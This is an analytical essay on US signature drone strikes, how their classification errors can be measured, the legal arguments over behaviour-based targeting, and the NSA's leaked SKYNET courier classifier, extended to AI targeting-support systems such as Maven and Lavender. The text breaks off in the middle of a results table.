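# What drone targeting practice reveals about delegating classification judgments to algorithms

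## Signature strikes, pattern-of-life analysis and how classification errors are measured

A signature strike is an attack, usually by drone, on unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern linked to militants. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gained broad authority for such strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008, and the United States later extended the practice to Yemen. The older form of drone killing is the personality strike, an attack on a named person on an approved target list.

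In a personality strike, the agency has to find one particular man, while in a signature strike it has to sort strangers into militants and everyone else, mostly from the air. Often nobody checks afterwards whether it sorted them correctly. Organisations now use software for this kind of sorting, both in war and well outside it. The drone campaign is an early case in which the sorting determined who was killed, and part of its record is public.

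### From a list of names to a list of behaviours

Before 2008, the CIA could in most cases kill only people named on its approved list. The Bush administration then secretly allowed the agency to strike suspected militants without knowing their full identities, and Barack Obama kept that permission in force, according to Cloud's May 2010 newspaper report, *Rules expand CIA drone use*.

The threshold for strikes fell in stages. *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, Zenko's 2012 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes press reports from February 2008 that operators could now hit convoys resembling those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided the risk to civilians looked low. President Bush loosened the test again that summer, and one of his officials told reporters, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

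Obama apparently did not understand signature strikes when he inherited the practice. In the journalist Daniel Klaidman's account, which Zenko retells, the CIA's deputy director explained to the new president that the agency could see military-age men associated with terrorist activity without necessarily knowing who they were. Obama said this was not good enough for him, but he let the practice continue. According to an extract from Klaidman's book in Newsweek, he did get one limit, which was that only the CIA director, or the deputy in the director's absence, could approve such a strike.

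A former senior intelligence official told Engel and Windrem (2013), in *CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes*, that signature strikes made up as many as half of all strikes in Pakistan at the campaign's height in 2009 and 2010. Unknown people made up a larger share of the dead. IRE's *CIA drones target unnamed suspects in Pakistan* (2010), a summary of Cloud's reporting, states that the agency had no names or only fragmentary information for the vast majority of the more than 500 people whom the US acknowledged killing since 2008. Both figures can be true because a missile aimed at a named man can also kill unknown people who are with him.

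Obama at first refused to allow signature strikes in Yemen. Becker and Shane (2012), in *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*, trace his refusal to a strike in December 2009 that killed its intended target and two neighbouring families. Common Dreams (2012), drawing on press accounts, reported that in April 2012 he allowed both the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) to fire on unidentified suspects there. Officials said that the Yemen criteria were tighter and required evidence of a threat to the United States, and they renamed the practice "terrorist attack disruption strikes". Zenko wrote that the new name was the only change anyone outside government could confirm.

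The method has continued beyond the campaign against al-Qaeda. Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues, in *‘Enemy KIA’*, reported that Pentagon officials used terms from the drone war, such as "target signature", when briefing Congress, and acknowledged that they did not know the names of the dead. Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that the briefers saw no need to positively identify people before striking. The attacks continue. Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reported six deaths on November 30.

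### What counted as a signature

The CIA has never published its list of signatures. The closest substitute is a collection of officials' remarks to the press, mostly anonymous, that ProPublica compiled in early 2013. Some describe something close to a hostile act, such as unknown people assembling a car bomb inside a compound. Others describe people's associates and movements, such as associating with known militants, travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, or, in the words of former Director of National Intelligence Dennis Blair, armed men "getting into pickup trucks and heading towards the Afghanistan border". The Yemen examples are narrower, such as a truck fitted out to attack the US embassy in Sanaa.

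Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave the broadest definition, "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". He had clashed with the CIA over the strikes and may have meant this more as a jibe than as a statement of the rule. Becker and Shane found that State Department officials had also complained to the White House that the criteria were too lax, and that a joke went round that the CIA took three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp. Sceptics also pointed out that men loading fertilizer onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers.

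These examples differ enormously in strength as evidence. A half-built car bomb has few innocent explanations, while being a man of 30 is very weak evidence of a threat. Officials told reporters that they combined signs and watched for days before acting, which would make their judgments considerably more reliable, but they declined to say how much evidence was enough.

### How pattern-of-life analysis worked

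Pattern-of-life analysis means watching the routines of a person or place, through video or phone data, to infer who someone is or what they are doing. No public document describes the CIA's full procedure, so this section draws on officials' accounts and leaked JSOC papers. Those papers mostly concern the hunt for named men, so they apply only imperfectly to signature strikes.

The analysis began with images from a drone, which might circle a compound for days. Officials told Cloud that the pictures were detailed enough to pick out the routine arrival of particular vehicles or the characteristics of individual people. But the view was incomplete. The Intercept, the news site that obtained the JSOC papers, explains that the military uses the term "blink" for a gap in coverage when a drone has to leave and no other aircraft can take over. Some operators compared the camera's narrow field of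 view to looking through a soda straw.

Drones could also carry a device that imitates a cell tower, forces a phone to connect and then locates it. A phone number or SIM card used this way is called a selector, an identifier that stands in for a person in surveillance data. Engel and Windrem describe the agency tracking an unknown person's meetings, calls and emails and comparing them with other people's to see whether that person shared connections with known militants. Informants also mattered, perhaps more than the technology. US officials told Reuters for *The drone affair* (2010) that in many cases the CIA could not have found the militants without Pakistani spies.

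An analyst then judged from the video, phone records and informants' reports whether the men in the compound were fighters. For named targets, CIA analysts wrote memos proposing additions to the list, and lawyers reviewed them, according to a news report carried by Boulder Weekly. Nobody has described an equivalent file for signature strikes. The recommendation went to the director and sometimes to Obama, who wanted to decide personally whenever the agency lacked "near certainty" that no civilian would die. If the strike was approved, a crew flying the aircraft by remote control fired the missile.

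Software and sensors collected the data, located handsets and matched some of the contacts. People chose the signatures, interpreted the behaviour, recommended strikes and ordered them. William Daley, Obama's chief of staff in 2011, said of the targeting process as a whole that "this is judgments made off of, most of the time, human intelligence". The National Security Agency experimented with machine learning to find couriers in Pakistani phone data, but most signature strikes came from people applying behavioural rules, not from a learned model.

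The history of drone targeting shows what happens to a classification task when the people sought are rare, the evidence is indirect and feedback on accuracy is scarce, though it cannot supply an algorithm's error rate. Those conditions are the same whether an analyst or a model does the classifying.

### Four measures of error

"How often was the CIA wrong?" sounds like one question, but it has several answers, and they can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Four terms keep them apart:

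- The **false alarm rate** is the share of non-targets that a classifier wrongly flags.
- The **miss rate** is the share of real targets that it fails to flag.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who are real targets.
- The **base rate** is the share of real targets in the whole population searched.

Suppose that 10 people in a population of 100,000 are real targets, and that a classifier has a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 50%. It finds 5 of the 10 targets and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 99,990 people.

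| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Non-targets | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

Precision is therefore 5 out of roughly 1,005, or about 0.5%, which means more than 99% of the flagged people are innocent. Someone who hears "1% false alarm rate" may well conclude that 99% of them are guilty. Overall accuracy is just as misleading, because this classifier labels 99% of the population correctly, while one that never flagged anybody would score 99.99%.

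In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

When targets are very rare, the share of flagged people who are real targets depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, *f*. For that share to reach half in the example, *f* would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 20,000.

A mediocre classifier can still be precise if the base rate is high. In a camp where 50 of 100 people are fighters, the same classifier flags 25 fighters and, on average, half a non-fighter, for a precision of about 98%. Much of the dispute over signature strikes is about whether the CIA faced a high or a low base rate, though neither side gave numbers. Counterterrorism officials told Becker and Shane that people in an area of known terrorist activity are probably up to no good, which amounts to claiming a high base rate. The fertilizer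 objection assumes a low one. Farmers vastly outnumber bombmakers, so most men with a truckload of fertilizer are farmers, even if every bombmaker has one too.

A second check helps only if it doesn't repeat the classifier's mistakes. If an analyst reviews the 1,005 flagged people with the same error rates as the classifier, but makes mistakes independently of it, about 2.5 real targets and 10 others remain, and precision rises from 0.5% to 20%. But an analyst who looks at the same phone records and finds the same things suspicious will tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier, and in the worst case the review removes no false alarms.

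Precision can be measured only where someone checks the classifications. When the US Coast Guard stops a suspected smuggling boat, its crew boards and searches it. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Senator Rand Paul published a letter showing that 21% of these interdictions turn up no drugs, which puts precision at about 79%. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of all innocent boats that the Coast Guard stops, is presumably far lower than 21%. The precision figure does not carry over directly to the military's boat strikes, because the military may choose its targets differently and a crew may dump its cargo before a boarding. It is still a useful benchmark, since a missile destroys the evidence that a boarding party would have collected. Cohen and colleagues quote Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, making the same complaint, that after a strike there are at most bodies, and no way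 of knowing what the boat carried.

### Three different ways to kill the wrong person

The four measures apply only to misidentification, which means mistaking a civilian for a fighter. In public debate, people tend to group every unintended death under "civilian casualties", which hides what went wrong and what might have prevented it.

The strike at Datta Khel in Pakistan on March 17, 2011 was probably a case of misidentification. US officials said the group was heavily armed and behaved like militants linked to al-Qaeda. Villagers and Pakistani officials said the gathering was a *jirga*, a community meeting, where local people were negotiating with a few militants over mining rights, and that 38 non-combatants were killed. In the classified records that Engel and Windrem reviewed, the CIA listed 20 to 22 dead and called them "other militants". A former US official told Engel and Windrem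 that it was a signature strike.

Strikes can harm bystanders even when the classifier is right. In January 2015 a US strike in Pakistan killed an al-Qaeda leader, Ahmad Farouq, along with two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Englund (2016), in *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?*, points out that the government was not certain whom it was targeting. It judged the place correctly but did not know the hostages were there, so a better way of telling militants from civilians by their behaviour would not have saved them. Officials sometimes foresee such deaths. In August 2009 the CIA found the Pakistani Taliban leader Baitullah Mehsud with his wife at her family's home. The White House approved a strike even though the CIA's director warned that it would certainly kill innocent people.

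The remaining error is to classify a person correctly but look for him in the wrong place. On January 13, 2006, CIA missiles hit the village of Damadola, apparently because the agency believed that al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, was there. The missiles killed at least 18 people, and US officials later admitted that all were local villagers. Phone tracking can lead to the same error, because the equipment locates a SIM card and the crew assumes that its owner is holding it, so a missile can hit a brother who has borrowed the phone.

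Signature strikes blur these lines because the thing being classified is often a gathering or a building. The White House press secretary described the target of the January 2015 strike as an al-Qaeda compound, according to News Sniffer's copy of a 2015 news report, *Inside Obama's drone panopticon*. If the villagers' version of Datta Khel is right, a few militants did attend, and a dead elder could count as a misidentified person or as a bystander to a correctly identified one, depending on whether the analysts judged each man or the meeting as a whole. A strike can count as a success when results are scored by gathering, even if scoring by person would show mostly errors.

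### What is still secret, and what evidence there is

In a November 2010 court filing, the American Civil Liberties Union asked for the CIA's standards on when, where and against whom it could use drones (ACLU, 2010). Two years later, Zenko wrote that no official had yet acknowledged or defended signature strikes on the record. The deaths of Weinstein and Lo Porto forced a partial admission in 2015. Neither the CIA's criteria for Pakistan nor any official list of signature strikes has been published.

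Outsiders rely on several sources, each biased in its own way. Officials who talk to reporters anonymously usually want to defend the programme or change it. Leaked records are better, but they use the agency's own labels, and Becker and Shane reported that the agency counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved otherwise after their deaths. Journalists and researchers have visited strike sites and interviewed survivors, in places where both militants and governments had reasons to influence the accounts. Outside groups have counted the dead, mainly from press reports. Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013) noted that by late 2013 these groups' estimates of civilian deaths since 2002 ranged from just over 200 to more than 1,000.

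Successful strikes become public more reliably than mistaken ones. In June 2015 a signature strike in Yemen killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, and the CIA learned only afterwards that he had been among the targets, according to Roll Call's *Al-Qaeda Leader Killed in Signature-Based Drone Strike* (2015). Officials also credited signature strikes with killing many senior al-Qaeda members in Pakistan. These deaths show that the signatures sometimes picked out dangerous men, but they are weak evidence of the method's precision, because a famous militant's death is more likely to be noticed than an unknown farmer's.

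All of this evidence concerns people the United States killed. With enough work, it can yield a rough estimate of precision. A false alarm rate or a miss rate would also require a count of the people analysts watched and left alone, and nobody has published one.

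## Can behaviour show that someone is a lawful target? The legal and scholarly arguments

The law of armed conflict allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters whose names they do not know, so a signature strike is not unlawful simply because its targets are unidentified. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 that the legality of such strikes "depends on what the signatures are". The New York City Bar (2014), a lawyers' association, took the same view in a report on the drone campaign.

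Every signature relies on two inferences. An analyst infers from people's behaviour that they belong to an armed group, and a commander infers from that membership that the law permits killing them. Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for a failure in the other.

### From behaviour to membership

"Enemy combatants look like everyone else," the Pentagon's Defense Science Board once wrote. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou (2015), in *Theorizing the Drone*, uses the line to open a chapter on pattern-of-life analysis. If militants mostly look and act like their neighbours, the value of a sign depends on how much more often militants show it than other people do:

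odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of militants who show it / share of others who show it)

Suppose a valley has one militant for every 1,000 other people, and militants are ten times as likely as the others to travel armed at night. An analyst who sees a man doing this should put the odds that he is a militant at 1 to 100. Two more signs of the same strength would make the odds even, but only if the signs are independent. Smugglers also travel armed at night, avoid checkpoints and change phones often. If the valley has many smugglers, an analyst who treats those three signs as independent will be far too confident that a man who shows all three is a militant.

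Contact with known militants has the same weakness. Militants phone other militants more than most people do, but so do their relatives and the people who sell them food. Chamayou quotes the journalist Gareth Porter, who objected that the military's link analysis, which maps who contacts whom, counted calls and visits without regard to the kind of relationship. His objection is strongest where analysts have only call records, because a recorded conversation or a good informant can show whether someone is a relative or a courier.

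### From membership to lawful target

Even someone correctly identified as a member of an armed group may not be a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose guidance the New York City Bar follows, holds that members of an armed group lose their protection from attack only while they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the fighting. Civilians who occasionally join the fighting lose their protection only during each hostile act.

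The New York City Bar illustrates the difference with a man who throws a rock at a tank. If he is a civilian, he regains his protection once the episode ends. If he belongs to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and his job there is to throw rocks at tanks, he remains a lawful target as long as he has that job. A drone camera would record the same thing in both cases. The ICRC accepts that "conclusive behavior" can prove a combat function, but its example is someone who repeatedly takes part in fighting on a group's behalf, which is much stronger evidence than most of the signatures officials have described.

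The United States takes the broader view that it may target any fighter in such a conflict. Some of its military lawyers go further and argue that every member of an armed group except medical and religious personnel is a legitimate target at all times. They consider it unrealistic to demand solid intelligence on each member's role when the enemy wears no uniform. Human Rights Watch objected in 2013 that the US appeared to be treating membership alone as sufficient grounds for targeting someone.

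This disagreement also affects the error rate. If a missile kills a man who belongs to the Taliban and works as its cook, he counts as a correct hit under the broad view and as a false alarm under the ICRC's. Two honest auditors with the same complete file could therefore report quite different precision figures.

Treating a group's members as lawful targets also presupposes a war. The New York City Bar looked for sufficiently intense violence and an organised opponent, and concluded that the US had been in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda since September 11, 2001 at the latest. The recent strikes on suspected drug boats are much harder to justify this way. An analysis on the legal website Just Security argues that there have been no war crimes "because there is no 'war'", and that the first question is whether anyone could lawfully target the people on board. Another Just Security article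 points out that the US military has for decades accepted that it must not use lethal force against civilians, even known lawbreakers, except in rare and extreme circumstances. If these articles are right, the people on board would not be lawful targets even if a classifier could identify smugglers' boats without error.

### Heller's sorting of the signatures

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2013) examined the signatures one by one in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, at a time when other scholars had paid almost no attention to their legality. In a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he explained that he asks two questions about any strike. The first, which he calls legal adequacy, is whether the signature, if true, would make a person targetable. The second, evidentiary adequacy, is whether there was enough evidence that the person was doing what the signature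 describes. The strike is lawful only if both answers are yes.

Heller worked from some 14 signatures reported in public. The lecture summary gives his verdict on six of them:

| Reported signature | Heller's verdict |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Adequate, though being armed is not enough by itself |
| A known al-Qaeda compound | Adequate, but if its main use is civilian, only while it also has a military use |
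| "Facilitating terrorist activity" | Depends on the meaning: guiding fighters or supplying ammunition during hostilities counts, while recruitment, financing, food and lodging do not |
| Military-age men in an area of known terrorist activity | Never adequate |
| Consorting with known militants | Never adequate |
| Groups of armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls | Never adequate |

Even with an adequate signature, such as transporting weapons, a drone crew has to interpret what it sees. Suppose the crew sees men load long crates onto a truck and drive towards a battle. If the crates hold rockets for al-Qaeda fighters, the men are taking part in hostilities and the crew may attack them. But the crew has to know that the crates hold rockets and whom the rockets are for. Heller notes that nearly all men in Yemen are armed. An arms dealer, or a tribe moving rifles to defend its own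 land, would look much the same from above. The New York City Bar notes that individual self-defence and violence between civilians do not count as taking part in the conflict.

Consorting with militants is an inadequate signature for a different reason. If flawless evidence showed that a man had visited a Taliban commander every week for a year, he might be a fighter, but he might also be the commander's brother, landlord or doctor, or an elder trying to negotiate with him. More footage of the visits would not settle the matter, because visiting a commander is not fighting. By Heller's own test, this signature is therefore legally inadequate, since even perfect evidence of the behaviour would not make the man targetable. The lecture summary, however, attributes the failure of all three inadequate signatures to lack of evidence.

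Heller called the military-age signature a remnant of the Vietnam War. In *Signature Strikes* (2012), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, he set the reported practice of counting military-age men as combatants beside a quotation from William Calley, the lieutenant whose orders led to the My Lai massacre. That practice concerned how officials counted people after a strike, which makes the comparison less damning. The US has formally denied that being of fighting age and near an armed group was enough to justify targeting a man. No public document shows whether anyone ever used the military-age signature alone.

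He also doubted that the CIA had the evidence it needed even for adequate signatures. He argued that analysts usually have to follow someone over time, using intercepted communications and human sources, to show that he belongs to an armed group. Most of the people killed were low- or mid-level militants, who seldom warranted that much effort, and they lived in places where he thought intercepts and informants were scarce. But US officials had told Reuters that Pakistani spies were indispensable to the campaign. Both claims could be true if informants could locate commanders but couldn't identify the people staying with them.

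The abstract in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) concludes that some signature strikes clearly comply with the law of war, while others break it or depend on evidence the US was unlikely to have. It also concludes that human rights law, whose stricter rules apply outside an armed conflict, would forbid most of the strikes that the law of war permits.

### The legal defence

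Defenders of the strikes begin from the purpose of the law of targeting, which *Precision and Balance in the Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2015) describes as a careful balance between a state's ability to fight effectively and the protection of people from needless harm. If lawyers read more into the rules than states agreed to, states may stop supporting the rules, which would leave civilians worse off. The ICRC similarly worries that a rule protecting members of armed groups between battles would encourage them to be "farmers by day and fighters by night".

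The law also requires reasonable belief, not certainty. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify a target. If in doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian and hold their fire until they reach the "level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". A wrongful death therefore does not by itself prove that a strike was unlawful, which is a serious point in the defenders' favour.

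But what is reasonable depends on how urgent the situation is, what intelligence is available and what harm a mistake would do, including to the attacker's own side. For a patrol under fire, these factors favour shooting quickly. A drone crew thousands of miles away is in no danger and can often wait, so under the same rule it should have to be more certain, unless the suspects are about to attack someone. Heller also pointed out that no international standard says how certain an attacker must be. If a commander fires whenever he is 60% sure, and his estimates are accurate, he will pick the wrong person four times in ten. Another might wait until he is 95% sure, and both could call their belief reasonable.

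Another defence is that soldiers have always fired on enemies without knowing their names. This is true, and a uniform is in effect a signature. It is an extremely good one, because soldiers wear it to identify themselves, civilians seldom wear it, and the law attaches consequences to it directly. A rifle and a pickup truck are weaker signs, because a great many farmers own them. The comparison answers the objection to killing people without knowing their names, but it does not show that travelling in an armed group is as good a sign as a uniform.

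The defence based on long surveillance is probably the best of the three. Chamayou quotes a US official who said that analysts could "patiently and carefully" build up a picture of where people go. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to judge an approaching car, while a drone crew may have watched the driver for a week. Long observation can reveal weapons training, or children in a house that looked like a barracks, and it lets a crew wait until bystanders leave. The Heritage Foundation's *Drone Strikes* concluded from public information that armed drones are particularly well suited to strikes that comply with the law of war. Public information can support that conclusion only weakly, because the signatures and the evidence behind individual strikes are still secret.

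Watching someone for longer helps only if it produces evidence that would look different if the person were innocent. If a landlord visits a tenant who happens to be a commander, a week of video of those visits is as ambiguous as a single day of it. A patrol can also question the driver or open the crates, which a drone cannot do. Drone images had limits too. Chamayou cites an incident in April 2011 in which US forces using drones failed to distinguish two Marines in full battle equipment from insurgents.

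### Anomalies, growing databases and two kinds of accuracy

Chamayou mainly disputes the idea that watching people's routines can reveal who is dangerous. In what US agencies call activity-based intelligence, analysts watch an area, collect data on movements and contacts, and pick out whoever stands out, rather than starting with a name and looking for the person. Letitia Long, then head of the agency that analyses US satellite and aerial imagery, compared the work in 2013 to searching an ocean for something that "might or might not be a fish". Chamayou writes that once the system has learned someone's habits, any departure from them can set off an alarm.

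Signature matching compares behaviour with a template of what militants do. Anomaly detection compares it with what is normal for a particular person or place, so it needs no description of a militant. But unusual behaviour is common. If each of 1,000 households breaks its routine one day in 50, about 20 will look abnormal on any given day, whether or not there is a militant in the area. The method may also miss a careful militant who keeps to a regular routine.

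Different activities can match the same template. Chamayou compares this to a shadow shaped like a large dog, which might come from a dog or a pair of hands. Someone who sees only the shadow cannot tell which. He is right that repeated views of the same shadow cannot add up to good evidence, but several independent signs can, so his conclusion that no quantity of such indications can establish the truth is too strong. His account of anomalies also fits surveillance better than it fits the decision to fire, since an agency can treat an anomaly merely as a reason to look more closely. The signatures that officials described to reporters were mostly templates, such as men assembling a car bomb.

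In *Governing Others* (2018), Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke argued that security agencies' algorithms produce a new kind of suspect, the anomaly, who is neither a declared enemy nor abnormal by some social or medical standard. In the data, an anomaly may appear as an isolated dot, a sudden spike in activity or a node in a network. This also makes legal review difficult, because a statistical outlier comes with no stated signature for a lawyer to assess. Heller could call "consorting with known militants" inadequate because someone had put it into words. Agencies could partly fix this problem by requiring an analyst to give a reason in ordinary language before anyone acts on a flag.

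Jutta Weber, a sociologist of technology, looked at the databases behind the kill lists. In her conference paper *Find, Fix, Finish*, she argued that the logic of data mining and modern databases encourages agencies to produce possible future targets. The systems she discusses include "NoSQL" databases, which accept new kinds of information without a redesign, so adding another person or attribute is easy. The title of her 2016 article, *Keep Adding. Kill Lists, Drone Warfare and the Politics of Databases*, sums up this tendency. In a related article, Suchman and her co-authors use the phrase "possibilistic logics" for security work concerned more with what might be the case than with what is likely.

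If a list holds 100 suspects and each has 30 contacts who are not on it, as many as 3,000 other people are one phone call away from a suspect. If analysts add 100 of those contacts, that number can roughly double, and each person they add by mistake casts suspicion on another 30. Software does not make this growth inevitable, since an agency can delete entries after a set period unless someone justifies keeping them. Without such a rule, an analyst has little reason to remove anyone, because deleting a real militant could end the analyst's career, while keeping an innocent person on the list harms somebody else.

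Lucy Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) distinguishes two claims that talk of "precision strikes" conflates. The first is that a weapon hits the point its operators chose, and the second is that they chose a legitimate target. Suchman argues that making weapons more accurate cannot resolve doubts about whether the target was legitimate. A missile that lands within a metre of its aim point is accurate in the engineer's sense even if it was aimed at the wrong man.

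Suchman compares this with a dispute over the US missile defence programme of the 1980s. The programme's critics distinguished between showing that a system met its specifications and showing that the specifications suited the world in which it would operate. She also draws on Jon Lindsay's account of serving with a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province. He found that the unit's targeting process reinforced its existing picture of the enemy and its preference for raids, and kept producing targets because that was its purpose.

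Her two kinds of accuracy are less separate in practice than in logic. A sharper camera helps guide a missile, and it can also show that what looked like a rifle is a shovel. Precise weapons also reduce harm to bystanders, even when the target has been misidentified. But if the object is a rifle, a sharper camera will not show which side its owner is on.

### The same arguments applied to AI

Recent work applies these criticisms to decision support systems, software that ranks or flags targets while a person formally decides. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) credits Chamayou with identifying the confusion between the two kinds of accuracy a decade earlier, and connects it to what machine-learning engineers call "ground truth", the labels that a system treats as correct answers in training and testing. One label used to train Project Maven, a Pentagon programme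 for finding objects in drone video, was "ISIS pickup truck". A model can learn to agree with the labellers 99% of the time, but if they judged a truck by who was seen with it, the model will repeat their guilt by association and the test will count those answers as correct.

Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who launched Maven, made the opposing case in 2021. He said that misidentification is the biggest cause of unintended attacks, that humans make such mistakes constantly, and that there is a "moral imperative" to pursue the hypothesis that AI would make fewer. Suchman calls this a leap of faith, because the automated system inherits the knowledge practices it is supposed to improve on. Her objection is weaker where the military can check the system's answers. Work also hoped to reduce attacks on friendly troops, and the military can check those identifications because it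 knows where its own people were. It can do something similar for tanks. Her objection is stronger when the system identifies members of an armed group, because the military has no comparable record of who truly belongs to one.

Fitzgerald's *Death by Data* (2025) argues that turning life into data biases an organisation towards action, because the analysis is meant to pre-empt what might happen. Weber's *A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence*, a German article on Lavender, observes that debate had concentrated on autonomous weapons and "meaningful human control" while military data science received little attention. Lavender is an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza by their resemblance to known militants. A person can approve every strike and still rely on a score built largely from associations that Heller would have rejected individually.

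More accurate identification would not remove the legal question either. Israel has used video, facial recognition and phone data to identify participants in the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, and a 2026 analysis on Just Security considers which of them it may lawfully target. Their names and past conduct may be well established, but matching a face to footage of the attack cannot show whether the person is a civilian who joined in that day and then went home or a member of Hamas's armed wing who still has a combat role. In the ICRC's view, the civilian regained his protection when he stopped taking part, while the armed-wing member remains targetable.

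## The leaked NSA slides on finding couriers by machine learning

No official has published an error rate for signature strikes. The closest thing to one comes from a test by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. By June 2012 its analysts had built a classifier to find al-Qaeda's couriers in the phone records of about 55 million selectors in Pakistan, and recorded how often it was wrong.

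In May 2015, The Intercept (2015) published two NSA presentations, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, on a project called SKYNET. The NSA wanted to find couriers because they lead to the people they serve. The CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place partly by following a courier's calling patterns.

### Travel searches and a courier classifier

The courier classifier was one of a set of tools called SKYNET. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), the presentation covering the whole set, describes software that searched call records from major Pakistani phone companies. An analyst could ask who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom each traveller called on arrival, and who else was nearby at the time. The software also looked for phones that only received calls and for people who often switched off their phones or swapped SIM cards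 or handsets.

These searches started from intelligence about how couriers moved. One slide shows a route between Waziristan and, probably, Faisalabad, "as described by the targets". But Faisalabad and Lahore are among Pakistan's largest cities, so many innocent people travel the same roads every week.

The classifier appears in the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a presentation dated June 5, 2012. The analysts wanted to know whether a handful of known courier phones could lead them to others that "behave similarly". They chose not to use call chaining (tracing who phones whom). This removed a common source of error, because a courier's brother would not score highly just for having called the courier.

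### How the test worked

The analysts had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards that they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Each pair identifies a phone subscription, and one man could have used several, though news reports often described the pairs as seven known terrorists.

The analysts calculated 80 features for each selector from its records, without listening to any calls. The features included measures of travel and calling habits, such as the number of different cell towers a phone had used and the average number of calls it received each day. The couriers' phones used more towers than a typical Pakistani phone, which meant their owners travelled more.

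The first classifier averaged the couriers' features to get a profile of a typical courier, which the analysts called a centroid. It then scored every other phone by how closely its features matched that profile.

To test the classifier, the analysts set aside one of the seven pairs, built the average from the other six, and checked how highly the classifier scored the pair they had set aside compared with randomly chosen Pakistani selectors. They repeated this for each pair. Nobody knew whether the randomly chosen people were innocent, so the analysts assumed they all were.

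In early experiments, the centroid's false alarm and miss rates were equal at 10 to 20%. It did much worse when the analysts limited the comparison group to phones seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and excluded phones belonging to the United States and its closest intelligence allies. This group was harder presumably because a courier looks more like a Pakistani truck driver than a foreign diplomat. An error rate therefore depends on the comparison group as well as the classifier.

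The analysts then tried a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than 40 towers in a month and, if so, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. The training program picks the questions that best separate the known couriers from everyone else. It builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples and considers only a random selection of features for each question, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. A phone's score is roughly the share of trees that classify its user as a courier.

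A random forest can use combinations of features that are lost in an average. Many people travel often and many rarely call anyone, but far fewer may do both. For this test, the analysts used 100,000 random selectors as the comparison group. They labeled the forests' features "Outgoing" in their results table, so the forests probably used only the features, out of the 80, that described outgoing activity.

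### The results

The analysts then looked for more training examples. They searched the NSA's intelligence reports for the word "courier" and one office's code, took the mobile numbers they found, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these selectors improved some of the results considerably:

| Classifier | False alarm rate when it misses half the couriers | Mean reciprocal rank | Already monitored, among the first 500 | Already monitored, among the first 100 |
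|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers plus selectors from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The false alarm column gives the share of random selectors that pass a threshold set so that half the held-out couriers pass. The analysts noted that the forest seldom raised a false alarm "if we're allowed to miss half of them". The last two columns come from a separate exercise, in which the analysts ranked all 55 million selectors and counted how many near the top were tasked, meaning that the NSA had already chosen to monitor them.

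Mean reciprocal rank measures how close to the top of the list the held-out couriers landed. A courier in 2nd place scores 1/2, one in 100th place scores 1/100, and the measure is the average of these scores. It worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14 with the added training data, while the false alarm rate improved more than twentyfold.

Both can happen at once because the mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on the few best-placed couriers. Suppose the first forest ranked two of the seven 2nd and 5th, two more at about 180th, and the rest far below. Its mean reciprocal rank would be about 1/10. If the second forest ranked four of them at about 8th and the rest far below, its mean would be about 1/14, even though it placed more couriers near the top. An analyst with time to check only five phones would prefer the first forest, while one who could check 100 would prefer the second.

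On their closing slide, the analysts reported that the added data had cut the false alarm rate to 0.008%. They also reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, but that figure came from a different forest, whose false alarm rate was 0.18%.

### What the rates mean for 55 million phones

If the NSA had flagged every selector that passed the threshold, a false alarm rate of 0.18% would have produced about 99,000 false alarms. At 0.008% there would have been about 4,400. To get from there to precision, the share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers, one also needs the number of couriers, which is unknown. Here are the results for two guesses:

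| False alarm rate | False alarms | Precision with 100 couriers | Precision with 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
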